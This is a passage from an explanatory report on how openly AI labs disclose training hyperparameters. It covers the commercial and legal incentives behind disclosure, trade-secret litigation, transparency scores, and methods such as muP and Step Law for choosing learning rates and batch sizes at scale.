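The reports from Moonshot and DeepSeek also show each lab building on the other's published methods. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a newsletter article, describes how Moonshot replaced DeepSeek's fixed adjustment for balancing experts with one calculated from the whole distribution of router scores, and argues that the new method reacts faster when the load changes. The two labs also dealt with extreme values in similar ways. *Kimi K3*, a second newsletter's walk-through of the report, gives Moonshot's limits on the two quantities inside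 each expert as 4 and 25. DeepSeek's limits were 10 and 10, so the product can't exceed about 100 in either design.

### What the detailed reports leave out

Training data is the largest omission. DeepSeek described V4's training text as mathematics, code, web pages, long documents and other high-quality material. Among the long documents, it favoured scientific papers and technical reports, and it removed machine-made pages that repeated a template. It did not list its sources or give proportions, although OpenAI had published proportions for GPT-3 in 2020. Rots says his implementation cannot reproduce K3's benchmark scores partly because he lacks Moonshot's private data.

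To make V4, DeepSeek first trained specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. It trained each specialist on worked examples and then with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several attempts at the same task against one another. DeepSeek then trained a single model to match the specialists' predictions on text that the single model had generated.

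DeepSeek referred readers to its earlier research for V4's reinforcement learning settings, saying only that it had stayed close to the ones used there. Its paper on R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, includes such settings. The version published in *Nature* lists a learning rate of 0.000003 for the first R1 model, which made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step. A reader can guess that V4's settings were similar, but reproducing the training would also require the tasks and the models that graded the answers.

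Moonshot trained nine specialists for K3, one for each combination of three subject areas and three levels of reasoning effort. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* puts the number of virtual machines created during training and evaluation at 51.2 million. This figure shows the scale of the work but isn't enough to reproduce it. As post-training becomes a larger share of model development, a full table of pretraining settings covers less of the training recipe than it did for GPT-3.

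### Other open-weight developers

Alibaba's 2025 report on Qwen3 gives the number of layers, heads and experts for each model and a total of 36 trillion training tokens. It also explains that Alibaba used formulas fitted to smaller runs to predict the best learning rate and batch size for each model, but it includes neither the formulas nor the resulting values. OpenAI had likewise described its forecasting methods for GPT-4 without publishing the full details. For GLM-4.5, a model with 355 billion weights, Zhipu did publish a peak learning rate of 0.00025 and a batch size that grew from 16 million tokens to 64 million over the first 500 billion tokens.

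Developers outside the best-known labs also publish detailed reports. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model of 688 billion weights built under a South Korean government programme for domestic AI. The model has 61 layers, a width of 7,168, and 256 experts, of which the router picks eight, as in DeepSeek-V3. The developers halved DeepSeek's 128 attention heads to 64, citing Moonshot's findings for Kimi K2. The model thus combines settings from two Chinese reports, much as BLOOM took its learning rate from the GPT-3 paper.

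*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (November 2026) covers a smaller model of 80 billion weights and describes its training in four stages. The first used 17.5 trillion tokens, and the next two lengthened the passages to 32,000 and then 256,000 tokens, with a lower learning rate and a smaller batch. The paper also reports that a longer 32,000-token stage did little for the model's handling of long text, so the developers spent most of that budget on the next stage. This result, which a table of final settings would leave out, could save other teams from trying the same thing.

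Nvidia comes close to full disclosure with its Nemotron models. It has released the weights, the training code and settings, and the data it has the right to redistribute. That condition matters because much of the text in a typical training set belongs to other people.

### The fully open projects

Ai2, Marin and the Apertus team publish weights, data, code and settings together. For Olmo 3, released in November 2025 with up to 32 billion weights, Ai2 also published models saved at intermediate points in training, so that researchers can study how abilities develop. Marin's members post their plans for experiments before running them, work in public during training, and leave the failures visible. When their 32-billion-weight model suffered repeated loss spikes, they changed its attention layers partway through training and published an account of what they had tried first.

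The Apertus team trained its largest model, with 70 billion weights, on 15 trillion tokens. It excluded websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling and applied the opt-outs to pages collected in earlier years too. Other researchers can rebuild the dataset with the team's scripts.

These projects' models have relatively few weights. Apertus 70B has about a fortieth as many as Kimi K3. But Apertus uses all its weights for every token, so training it took more computation than its size suggests. Training took roughly 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about twice as much as Kimi K2 and nearly two-thirds as much as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. So a public project has documented a training run roughly as large as those of the major Chinese open-weight models, though not as large as those of the leading closed models.

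### Which models are the largest?

Whether developers still publish hyperparameters for the largest models depends on how one measures size. The models below are those whose developers have published most of the relevant numbers.

| Model | Total weights | Active weights | Training tokens | Approximate compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 2.78 trillion | 104 billion | Undisclosed | Unknown |
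| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1.04 trillion | 33 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Apertus 70B (2025) | 70 billion | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |

The largest models with a published count of total weights are open-weight, and their developers have documented them at least partly. K3 is the largest, followed by V4-Pro. Closed models could easily be larger. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said in November 2025 that Grok 3 and Grok 4 used a model of 3 trillion weights, which would put them slightly ahead of K3. That figure comes from an interview, not a technical report, and doesn't indicate how many of the weights are active.

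The order changes when the models are ranked by training compute. Llama 3 405B, which Meta documented in full in 2024, used about four times as much compute as V4-Pro. K3 would have needed about 61 trillion training tokens to match Llama, nearly four times K2's 15.5 trillion. The most heavily trained model with a nearly complete public table of settings may therefore be more than two years old.

The most capable models are closed. DeepSeek judged that V4-Pro's reasoning was about three to six months behind the best models. K3 came closer and ranked first on WebDev Arena, where people compare websites built by anonymous models. But it scored 56% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, compared with 63% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 58% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On CritPt, a test of research-level physics, K3 scored 23.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.3%.

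Later open models have the same weakness. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which is not a Moonshot report despite its name, describes a 375-billion-weight model released in November. The model ranked first or second among open-weight models on most coding and agent tests, and beat GPT-5.6 Terra, another closed OpenAI model, on one test of tool use. Its developers named hard scientific reasoning as the main remaining gap.

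### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Hyperparameters are only part of what a developer can disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each of which measures whether a company discloses something specific. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power, 30 cover the model itself and its testing, and 36 cover its distribution, use and effects.

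The researchers asked 23 companies to submit reports on their practices. They gathered the information themselves for six of the 13 they scored: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. They used AI agents to help with the search and checked everything the agents found.

The mean score was about 40 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and disclosed six things that no other company did. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored lowest, at 14 each. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba made up a middle group that averaged 36.

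DeepSeek's place in that group looks odd for a company that prints its learning rates, but no indicator asks about learning rate, batch size or optimiser. The nearest are these:

- whether the company discloses every stage of the model's development, and the learning objective of each
- whether it releases code with which others could train and run the model
- whether it gives a detailed description of the architecture
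- whether it discloses the compute used in the final training run, and the amount of data

A company could satisfy all of these criteria without publishing a learning rate, unless its code contained one. DeepSeek gets no direct credit for publishing its optimisation settings, and it loses points for not disclosing its data sources, its energy use and how people use its models. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged only 30, while IBM and AI21 Labs, the other two developers of open models in the index, averaged 81. The index is good evidence that releasing weights doesn't guarantee openness about anything else, but weak evidence about hyperparameters.

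The index's yearly means are also hard to compare, because the researchers changed their method each year. The means were 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. In 2023 the researchers used only information that was already public. In 2024 they required companies to submit reports, which revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators per company. In 2025 they rewrote the indicators and also scored companies that had not submitted a report. Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI entered the index for the first time that year. Some of the 18-point fall therefore comes from harder questions and a different set of companies.

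Meta's score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell 29 points between 2024 and 2025, and OpenAI's fell 14. Among the six companies that appear in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but last and second-to-last in 2025. Wan and colleagues also found companies withholding facts that they had once disclosed. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, reported its training compute as 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024 but gave no figure a year later.

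## What commercial reasons are there to withhold or publish?

Finding good hyperparameters is expensive because a lab may train hundreds of small models to choose the settings for one large run. If the lab publishes those settings, rivals can use them for free. Some labs withhold them to prevent this. Others publish because they expect something in return, such as recruits, reputation or users.

### A lead over rivals

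Ilya Sutskever defended OpenAI's silence about GPT-4 in 2023 by telling The Verge that the model had taken nearly everyone at OpenAI a very long time to develop, and that many companies wanted to do the same thing. Secrecy can benefit a lab commercially even if it only delays competitors, because the lab gets most of the benefit of a new method before they have it. Google DeepMind's six-month embargo on strategic papers is consistent with this reasoning.

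David Robusto, a policy analyst at Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, compared the documentation of seven models from five American companies. In Tech Brew's *Report points to gaps in what tech companies share about AI models*, he said that competitors could pick up "any sort of inch" a company gave them. He also attributed the gaps to the staff time needed to document every update. That may well explain thin notes on a minor release, but not the missing learning rate in OpenAI's 98-page report on GPT-4, since the engineers already knew the number.

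Describing a training run can also help people sue over it. In June 2023 the novelists Paul Tremblay and Mona Awad sued OpenAI for copyright infringement. The GPT-3 paper had listed two collections of books, called only Books1 and Books2, and given the size of each in tokens. The novelists' lawyers estimated from those sizes that Books2 held about 294,000 titles, and they argued that only pirate libraries offered so many. The next month Sarah Silverman and two other writers sued Meta, using the list of data sources in the first Llama paper.

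A company with this worry has good reason to be vague about its data, but much less reason to hide a learning rate, which reveals nothing about whose books the company used. The risk in publishing token counts falls somewhere between the two, as the Books2 estimate shows.

### Anthropic's filing to go public

Losing an advantage is more expensive for labs now that they spend so much. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that its amended filing gives third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion and commitments to buy $895.4 billion of computing capacity. At the third quarter's rate, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter but an operating loss of $567 million in the third, when it spent $5 billion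 on short-term computing capacity. To meet these bills, it needs customers who will keep paying for its models when cheaper ones are available, and a published training recipe might help somebody build a cheaper one.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes the core of Anthropic's business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to develop better AI. He reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not manage this. A company with such a plan has a particular reason to guard its training methods, because each improvement is supposed to help produce the next.

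EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month while it strengthened its defences against theft of model weights. Anthropic also warned that safety measures might slow its progress against competitors. The delay is strong evidence that Anthropic values its weights, but only indirect evidence about hyperparameters, because a thief who had only the hyperparameters would still need the data, the chips and months of training to produce the finished model that stolen weights provide.

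Outside shareholders will have little say in what Anthropic publishes. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust generally elects most of the board, and a single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its public purpose, the responsible development of AI. Its directors could therefore defend a disclosure that cost shareholders money.

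### Trade secrets and patents

Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, an American company that keeps its settings secret can sue anyone who steals them. In Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, Sarah Tishler, a trade secret litigator, writes that the company must show that it had a trade secret and took reasonable measures to protect it, and that the defendant acquired, disclosed or used it by improper means. The Act defines a trade secret as information that has economic value because other people don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means.

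A peak learning rate could meet that definition if a rival would otherwise have to use computing time to find one. Other settings probably wouldn't. DeepSeek was still using GPT-3's published β₁ and weight decay in 2026, so a court would likely treat those values as generally known. But American courts can protect an unusual combination of familiar elements, so a complete table of settings might qualify even if most of its entries wouldn't.

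xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in 2025, shows what a lab might offer as proof of reasonable measures. xAI said that it limited access to the code for its Grok models to a small group, monitored unusual downloads and made employees sign confidentiality agreements. Staff who left had to certify that they had returned or deleted everything confidential.

Publication ends this protection for good. Once a lab has published a learning rate, it cannot withdraw the paper and sue people who use the number. If a thief posts a secret setting online and it becomes widely known, the lab can still sue the thief but generally can't stop everyone else from using it. A lab that is unsure whether to disclose a setting has a reason to wait, because it can publish later.

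A developer that releases a model's weights gives up any trade secrets in the architecture but can still keep the learning rate and schedule secret, as OpenAI apparently has done with gpt-oss.

Patents work on the opposite principle, because the inventor has to publish in order to get one:

| | Trade secret | Patent |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | None; publication ends protection | Enough for a skilled reader to make and use the invention |
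| Duration | As long as the secret lasts | Usually 20 years from filing |
| A rival who finds the same thing independently | May use it | Still needs permission |
| Main difficulty for a training setting | Proving that someone took and used it | Getting the patent, then detecting infringement |

A lab that invents a new design can both patent it and publish it, as Google did with the transformer, which it published in 2017 and also patented. A learning rate is less suited to a patent. American courts do not allow patents on mathematical formulas as such, and in April 2025 a federal appeals court rejected patents that merely applied ordinary machine learning to a new kind of data. Even a valid patent on a range of learning rates would be hard to enforce, because rivals train their models in private, and it would reveal to them which range to try.

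### Staff who change jobs

Companies can also lose secrets when employees leave. xAI alleged that eight engineers and executives left for OpenAI in quick succession in the summer of 2025, and that some took confidential material. It alleged that one engineer, Xuechen Li, uploaded xAI's entire source code to a personal cloud account, and that another, Jimmy Fraiture, copied code to his own device. The secrets xAI said were stolen included its training and fine-tuning processes, so the case might have shown how a court would treat a training recipe.

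OpenAI answered that Li had never worked there and that Fraiture had deleted the files before he joined. In February 2026 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, dismissed the suit but allowed xAI to revise it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reports that she wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", only to eight people who had left xAI at around the same time. xAI had alleged no facts showing that OpenAI induced anyone to steal, or that the former employees used stolen secrets at OpenAI. MLex's *OpenAI wins dismissal of xAI trade secret US lawsuit* (2026) quotes her as saying that xAI might have claims against a couple of the employees.

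A court order that xAI had won earlier weakened its case. The order barred Li from any role at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its files, and OpenAI then withdrew his job offer. As Tishler points out, this made it hard for xAI to argue that OpenAI had benefited from what he took.

The revised complaint concerned a presentation that OpenAI had requested while recruiting an xAI engineer, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI defeats xAI trade secrets case over recruiting presentation* (2026). Lin dismissed it in June 2026 and did not allow another revision. In the order, quoted in MLex's *Musk's xAI loses US trade secret case against OpenAI* (2026), she wrote that asking a candidate to discuss previous work is "a routine part of the hiring process" and does not by itself suggest that the employer wanted anything confidential. She added that a different rule could make employers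 liable whenever they asked about past work, according to The Law Reporters' *US Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Li, who denies wrongdoing, still faces a separate suit from xAI.

Lin did not decide whether training processes count as trade secrets, or how a company could prove that a rival had used them. Proving use may be the harder problem. Tishler's most useful precedent is a 2019 case in which WeRide, a self-driving car company, accused a former chief executive's new firm of using its code. WeRide could not see the firm's software, so its expert testified that nobody could have independently developed the driving abilities the firm showed ten weeks after another employee left WeRide. The firm had also mounted its radar in the same unusual place as WeRide. The judge found this evidence enough for a preliminary order against the firm.

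Stolen hyperparameters would seldom leave such evidence. Two labs that carefully tune similar models should arrive at similar learning rates, and the loss changes so little near the best value that a thief could alter the learning rate without harming the model. The weights would be little help either, so a plaintiff would probably need internal records. It can demand those only if its complaint survives the kind of motion that ended xAI's case.

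A learning rate is also short enough to remember, so an engineer can pass it on without leaving a download for the old employer to find, though doing so may break a confidentiality agreement. Courts in some states will restrain a former employee whose new job would inevitably involve using the old employer's secrets. California's courts reject that doctrine, and the state does not enforce agreements that bar people from joining a competitor. In 1999 the legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued that this freedom to move had helped Silicon Valley outgrow the technology industry around Boston, because know-how spread as people changed jobs.

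It is hard to know how many settings spread this way, since neither the engineer nor the new employer has any reason to report it. The exact numbers may be the least valuable part of what engineers take with them, because the best values change with the model, batch size and optimiser. Knowing how a lab chooses its settings, and which expensive experiments failed, would be useful for longer. Secrecy probably works least well against the richest rivals, because they can hire people from the lab that made a discovery, while a university group or small company usually has to wait for a paper.

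### What a developer gains by publishing

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that a closed approach gives only a temporary advantage when a technology is changing quickly, and that DeepSeek's real protection was its team and the experience they had built up. He said the company lost nothing by publishing papers. Engineers found it rewarding when others followed their work, and openness earned respect that helped attract people. His account supports Ben Cottier's guess about the role of recruitment. Publishing must have some downside, since it also helps competitors, but it does less harm to a lab that relies on its team to keep making improvements.

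Publishing training details also makes surprising results easier to believe. DeepSeek said that V3's main training run had used 2.66 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, far less than many people expected. Readers could check this using the published counts of active weights and training tokens, which imply about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Dividing that by the chip time gives roughly 340 trillion operations per second for each chip, about a third of the H800's rated speed in a standard 16-bit number format, so the claim was plausible. The check doesn't require the learning rate, so credibility is a better argument for disclosing size and compute than for disclosing a learning rate.

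Moonshot had a more immediate reason to release its weights. It stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Krywko (2026, *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*) that other companies can run the model on hardware they have already bought, which spreads it much further than Moonshot could alone. Moonshot can still sell subscriptions and access through its own service. American restrictions on chip exports make the strategy more attractive to Chinese labs, though Chan doesn't think they fully explain it. Moonshot did not comment, so this is an outsider's interpretation of its motives.

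The argument also applies only to the weights. A hosting company needs the weight files and the architecture to run Kimi K3, but not the learning-rate schedule. Customers who want to know what a model learned from would ask about the data first. Moonshot and DeepSeek could attract nearly all the same users without publishing any optimisation settings, so Liang's reasons, recruitment and reputation, probably better explain why they publish them.

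Nvidia has an incentive to publish because it earns most of its money from the chips and other equipment that people use to train and run models. When it publishes the recipe for a Nemotron model, another company that uses the recipe may well buy more of its chips. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models, so a company that used their recipes could become a competitor.

### Do challengers close when they catch up?

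DeepSeek and Moonshot publish training details even though they are strong enough to have something worth hiding. A common explanation is that leading companies keep secrets to protect their lead, while a company that is behind gives away little by publishing and can gain users, recruits and attention. If that is right, such a company would probably become more secretive as it catches up.

The French start-up Mistral fits this pattern well. It made its name with downloadable models, but in February 2024 it withheld the weights of Mistral Large, which it ranked second to GPT-4 among models available through a commercial service. By December 2025 it had fallen well behind the leaders, and it released Mistral Large 3 with open weights. Alibaba has released the weights of many Qwen models but withheld those of Qwen3-Max, its most capable model when it appeared in September 2025.

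Meta fits this pattern less well. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2024 that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so giving Llama away did not undercut its income. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source, and the Muse models that followed are closed. But Llama 4 had disappointed many developers between those two statements, so Meta closed its models after losing ground to competitors. Its earlier openness may have depended more on having another source of income than on how its models compared with competitors'. Consistent with this, Robusto found that large technology companies were generally more open about their models than AI start-ups were.

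Meta withheld learning rates a year before it withheld weights, which suggests that companies stop publishing training settings first. That order makes commercial sense because weights attract users, while learning rates mostly help rival engineers. Moonshot may have begun a similar retreat with Kimi K3, which came closer to the best closed models than K2 had, and for which it disclosed fewer optimisation settings. DeepSeek has not retreated in this way so far, since it described the schedule for V4.1-Flash more exactly than the one for V4.

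## How much would a competitor gain from knowing them?

A competitor would probably not gain much from knowing any single hyperparameter, at least if it is well funded. The most direct estimate comes from Ben Cottier's 2022 comparison of models similar to GPT-3. He judged that by publishing GPT-3's hyperparameters, OpenAI saved anyone replicating the model about 8% of the total compute, or roughly $440,000. His 90% interval ran from 1% to 20% of the compute, or from $68,000 to $1.6 million.

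### How Cottier reached 8%

Cottier began with the share of a project's compute that goes on choosing settings. His own intuition was 35%, with an interval from 10% to 80%. A researcher who had trained large language models at an industry lab told him it was perhaps 10%, and certainly between 1% and 30%. Cottier gave the researcher's answer three times the weight of his own:

(3 × 10% + 35%) / 4 ≈ 16%

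He averaged the ends of the two intervals in the same way, which gave a range of about 3% to 40%. He then halved all his figures, because a team without GPT-3's table could still have started from other models' published settings. He converted the resulting 8% into dollars using his own estimate that Meta spent about $6 million on compute for OPT-175B, its replication of GPT-3.

The estimate combines one man's intuition, one expert's recollection and a round-number discount, without measurements from any training run. The two opinions differed by a factor of more than three. The estimate also describes the methods of 2022, and cheaper ways of finding settings have spread since then. The interval is more informative than the 8% and suggests that the table had some value to a replicator but replaced only a small part of the work.

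### The team that copied GPT-3

EleutherAI used the GPT-3 table in this way. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) wrote in *GPT-NeoX-20B* that they could not feasibly run a sweep, a series of trial runs with different settings, for a model with 20 billion weights. OpenAI had not trained a GPT-3 model of that size, so EleutherAI chose a learning rate between those of the 13-billion and 175-billion-weight GPT-3 models. They took the batch size of the largest model, about 3.15 million tokens, because it made better use of their processors. They also kept GPT-3's β values, but chose a weight decay of 0.01 instead of 0.1 after small experiments.

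The run succeeded. On 32 tests, GPT-NeoX-20B beat a 13-billion-weight model from Meta on 22 and lost on four. But it was also larger than Meta's model and had different training data, so the result doesn't show that the borrowed settings were good. Black and colleagues thought the settings were almost certainly "no longer optimal, and potentially never were", because their architecture, their data and their way of splitting text into tokens all differed from OpenAI's. They could not afford to find out how far from optimal the settings were.

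Cottier's best guess was that copying the settings shortened EleutherAI's project by two weeks, with a range of zero to six weeks. EleutherAI had worked on its training code for more than a year.

### Scaling up settings from a small model

A developer doesn't need a rival's hyperparameter table if it can tune a small model with little compute and adapt the result to a large one, a method called hyperparameter transfer. Copying the small model's learning rate unchanged usually fails, because the best rate changes with width.

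The reason lies in how a layer calculates its output. Each unit in a hidden layer multiplies every input by a weight and adds up the results, so in a layer of width n it adds n terms. At the start of training the weights are random, and many of the terms cancel out. The changes made during training mostly don't cancel, because the optimiser moves each weight in the direction that pushes the output the same way. Under Adam, each weight moves by about the learning rate at every step. The total effect is therefore roughly:

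change in output ≈ n × learning rate × typical size of an input

If a developer doubles a model's width and keeps the learning rate, each step changes the output twice as much, and training can become unstable. Halving the learning rate returns the change per step to its original size.

*Tensor Programs V* (2022) turns this reasoning into a full set of rules, called maximal update parametrisation. The work came from researchers at Microsoft and OpenAI, including Jakub Pachocki, who is now OpenAI's chief scientist. For hidden layers trained with Adam, the rule is:

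learning rate for large model = learning rate for small model × (small width / large width)

If a learning rate of 0.002 works best at a width of 256, then a model with a width of 8,192, which is 32 times as wide, needs 0.002 / 32 = 0.0000625 for its hidden layers. GPT-3's settings roughly followed this pattern. The largest model was 16 times as wide as the smallest and had a tenth of its learning rate.

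The table that converts tokens into lists of numbers keeps the original learning rate of 0.002, because each token selects one row and there is no sum that grows with width. Lowering the rate everywhere would leave this table almost untrained in a very wide model. The rules also change the starting values of the output layer and the scaling inside attention. A published learning rate is therefore hard to interpret if the developer doesn't say which rules it used, since 0.002 and 0.0000625 both correctly describe the run in the example.

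The whole procedure has three steps:

1. Write the large model so that its learning rates and starting values follow the rules.
2. Build a narrow version, called a proxy, and train it many times with different settings.
3. Give the large model the proxy's best settings, adjusted by the rules.

*Tensor Programs V* includes a test on the 6.7-billion-weight version of GPT-3, which has a width of 4,096. The proxy had a width of 256 and about 40 million weights, 168 times fewer. The researchers ran a random search on the proxy, then trained the large model once with the best settings. Tuning took 7% as much compute as pretraining the large model. The tuned model reached a loss of 1.98 on held-out text, compared with 2.03 for a model they retrained with OpenAI's original settings. The tuned model's test results were comparable to those of the 13-billion-weight GPT-3.

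The cost figure is sound, but the improvement is harder to attribute. The researchers discovered afterwards that the retrained model used a different form of attention. They had also trained their own model with more precise arithmetic, after training repeatedly diverged at lower precision. Either difference could explain some of the improvement. If the settings explain much of it, the values OpenAI published in 2020 were some way from the best, and teams that copied them got worse results than they could have.

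Another experiment in *Tensor Programs V* shows more clearly why the rules matter. The researchers tried 256 combinations of settings on a model of 13 million weights and used the rules to transfer the best to BERT-large, an older Google design with 350 million. The large model beat a well-tuned published version, but training diverged when they copied the same kind of small-model settings without the rules.

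The proxy can stay the same size while the large model grows, so tuning can be a smaller share of a larger run's cost. Cottier's 8% may therefore be too high for a lab that uses these methods today.

### Formulas fitted to many runs

Another approach needs no special rules for each layer. Researchers train many models of different sizes, find the best settings for each, and fit a formula to the results. Li and colleagues, several of whom worked at the Chinese AI company StepFun, call theirs Step Law:

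learning rate = 1.79 × N^(−0.713) × D^(0.307)

batch size in tokens = 0.58 × D^(0.571)

N is the number of weights, excluding the table that converts tokens into numbers, and D is the number of training tokens. By this formula, doubling the model's size lowers the best learning rate by 39%. Doubling the number of training tokens raises it by 24% and raises the best batch size by 49%.

Li and colleagues fitted the formula to models of 60 million to 1 billion weights, trained on 2 billion to 100 billion tokens. They left the largest combination, 1 billion weights and 100 billion tokens, out of the fit to test the formula. For that combination, the formula gives a learning rate of about 0.0016 and a batch of 1.1 million tokens. The resulting loss was 0.09% above the lowest they found in an exhaustive search. Four older formulas, including ones from OpenAI and DeepSeek, gave losses 0.37% to 0.95%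 above that lowest value.

These small gaps in loss correspond to larger gaps in compute, because loss falls slowly as compute increases. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* found that it falls roughly as compute to the power −0.05. At that rate, making up a gap of 0.09% takes about 2% more compute, while making up the older formulas' gaps takes 8% to 21% more. The conversion is rough, and the comparison was somewhat unfair to the older formulas, most of which assumed a different final learning rate. Still, it suggests that a modest error in the settings can waste as much compute as Cottier thought a published table would save.

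Developers have published enough about some large models to check the formula well outside the range of the fit. Putting those models' sizes and token counts into Step Law gives the following:

| Model | Learning rate: formula | Learning rate: published | Batch: formula | Batch: published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.000058 | 0.00006 | 2.1 million | 3.2 million |
| Llama 3 405B | 0.00011 | 0.00008 | 20 million | 4 million, rising to 16 million |
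| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.00007 | 0.00022 | 19 million | 63 million |

The formula's results for GPT-3 and Llama 3 differ from the published learning rates by about a third or less, although Llama 3 has 405 times as many weights as the largest model in the experiments. For DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, the formula gives only a third of the actual rate. DeepSeek's larger batch explains part of the difference. A common rule scales the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, which would raise the formula's result to about 0.00013. The developers' choices in the table may not have been the best available, but a competitor with only the formula could have started close to two of the three published learning rates.

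Step Law also held fairly well when Li and colleagues changed the models' shape and the training data. Six differently shaped models, each with 430 million weights, had their best settings in the same narrow range. When the researchers added Chinese text, or raised the share of computer code to 57%, the formula's settings still gave a loss within 0.25% of the best. Li and colleagues valued the computing time for their experiments at over $1 million, but other developers can use the formula for free.

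Researchers are still adjusting such formulas. *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (2026) recalibrates Step Law for models with fewer than 59 million weights, and notes that comparing its predictions with measured results is meaningless unless the optimiser and schedule are fixed. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) separates the amount of training text into the number of steps and the batch size. Its formula can therefore estimate the loss for a batch size that isn't ideal, which is useful to developers whose hardware determines the batch size.

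### Mixture-of-experts models

Most of this research began with dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Mixture-of-experts models complicate the rules because each expert receives only part of the batch. DeepSeek-V4-Pro sends each token to six of 384 experts. With a batch of 94.4 million tokens, an average expert trains on only about 1.5 million per step, while the attention layers train on the whole batch.

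*μ-Parametrization for Mixture of Experts* (2025) extends maximal update parametrisation to mixture-of-experts models. The best learning rate stayed roughly constant as width increased, though it drifted slightly upward. A simpler version, which applied the rules for dense models to each expert and left the router unchanged, also worked.

In *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Experts Layers*, Jiang, Bordelon and colleagues (2026) then varied depth and the number and size of the experts as well as width. They tuned models with 38 million active weights and transferred the settings to models with about 2 billion total weights. The best learning rate and starting values carried over as long as the share of active experts stayed the same. They did not expect transfer to work when that share changed, because each expert would process a different fraction of the batch. Their main runs were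 also very short, at 1 billion tokens, and did not cover batch size or the choice of schedule.

Kakao, a South Korean internet company, ran a much larger test. In *Let's Scale Step by Step*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) needed a learning rate for a model with 155 billion weights, 17 billion of them active, and 10 trillion training tokens. They first confirmed on small models that their version of the rules kept the best learning rate steady as width grew eightfold. Then they trained a proxy a quarter as wide as the final model, with 3.3 billion active weights, on about 500 billion tokens at several learning rates.

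Kim and colleagues took a series of saved models from each proxy run. At every 10 billion tokens, they fitted a curve of loss against learning rate and found the rate with the lowest loss. This best rate fell slowly as training went on. Extending the trend to 10 trillion tokens, twenty times as many as the proxies were trained on, gave a rate of 0.000385. They trained the full model at that rate and saw no loss spikes.

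They put the full run at 98 times the compute of the five proxy runs together, which would make the search about 1% of the full run's compute. Their other figures imply about 5%. By the usual formula, the full run took about 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the five proxies about 5 × 10²², so the factor of 98 fits a single proxy run better. Either way, the search took relatively little compute. The full run was stable and had good test scores, so a learning rate of 0.000385 was workable, but another might have been better. Checking would have required a sweep at full scale, which would have taken too much compute.

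Zhou, Xing and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory compared the two approaches directly in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026). They fitted a formula to models of up to 3 billion weights, then used both the formula and transfer to train models of 4 billion and 12 billion weights on 500 billion tokens. The formula's learning rate gave better results at both sizes. After a final stage of training on higher-quality text, the 4-billion-weight model scored 43.5% with the formula and 42.2% with transfer on MMLU, a broad exam-style test. On a Chinese equivalent, the scores were 42.8% and 40.6%.

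Zhou and colleagues' explanation was that newer architectures had already solved the problem that the transfer rules address. Many models now rescale some quantities inside attention to keep them from growing too large. With this rescaling, the values inside the models did not grow uncontrollably as width increased, even without the transfer rules. When they left the rescaling out of the calculation, the growth reappeared. Giving different parts of the model their own learning rates also made almost no difference to the loss.

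Kim and colleagues used a different optimiser, Muon, and didn't try a fitted formula on their full model, so their success doesn't contradict this result. The disagreement matters less to a competitor than to researchers, because both methods are public and both produced working models.

### Where the rules break down

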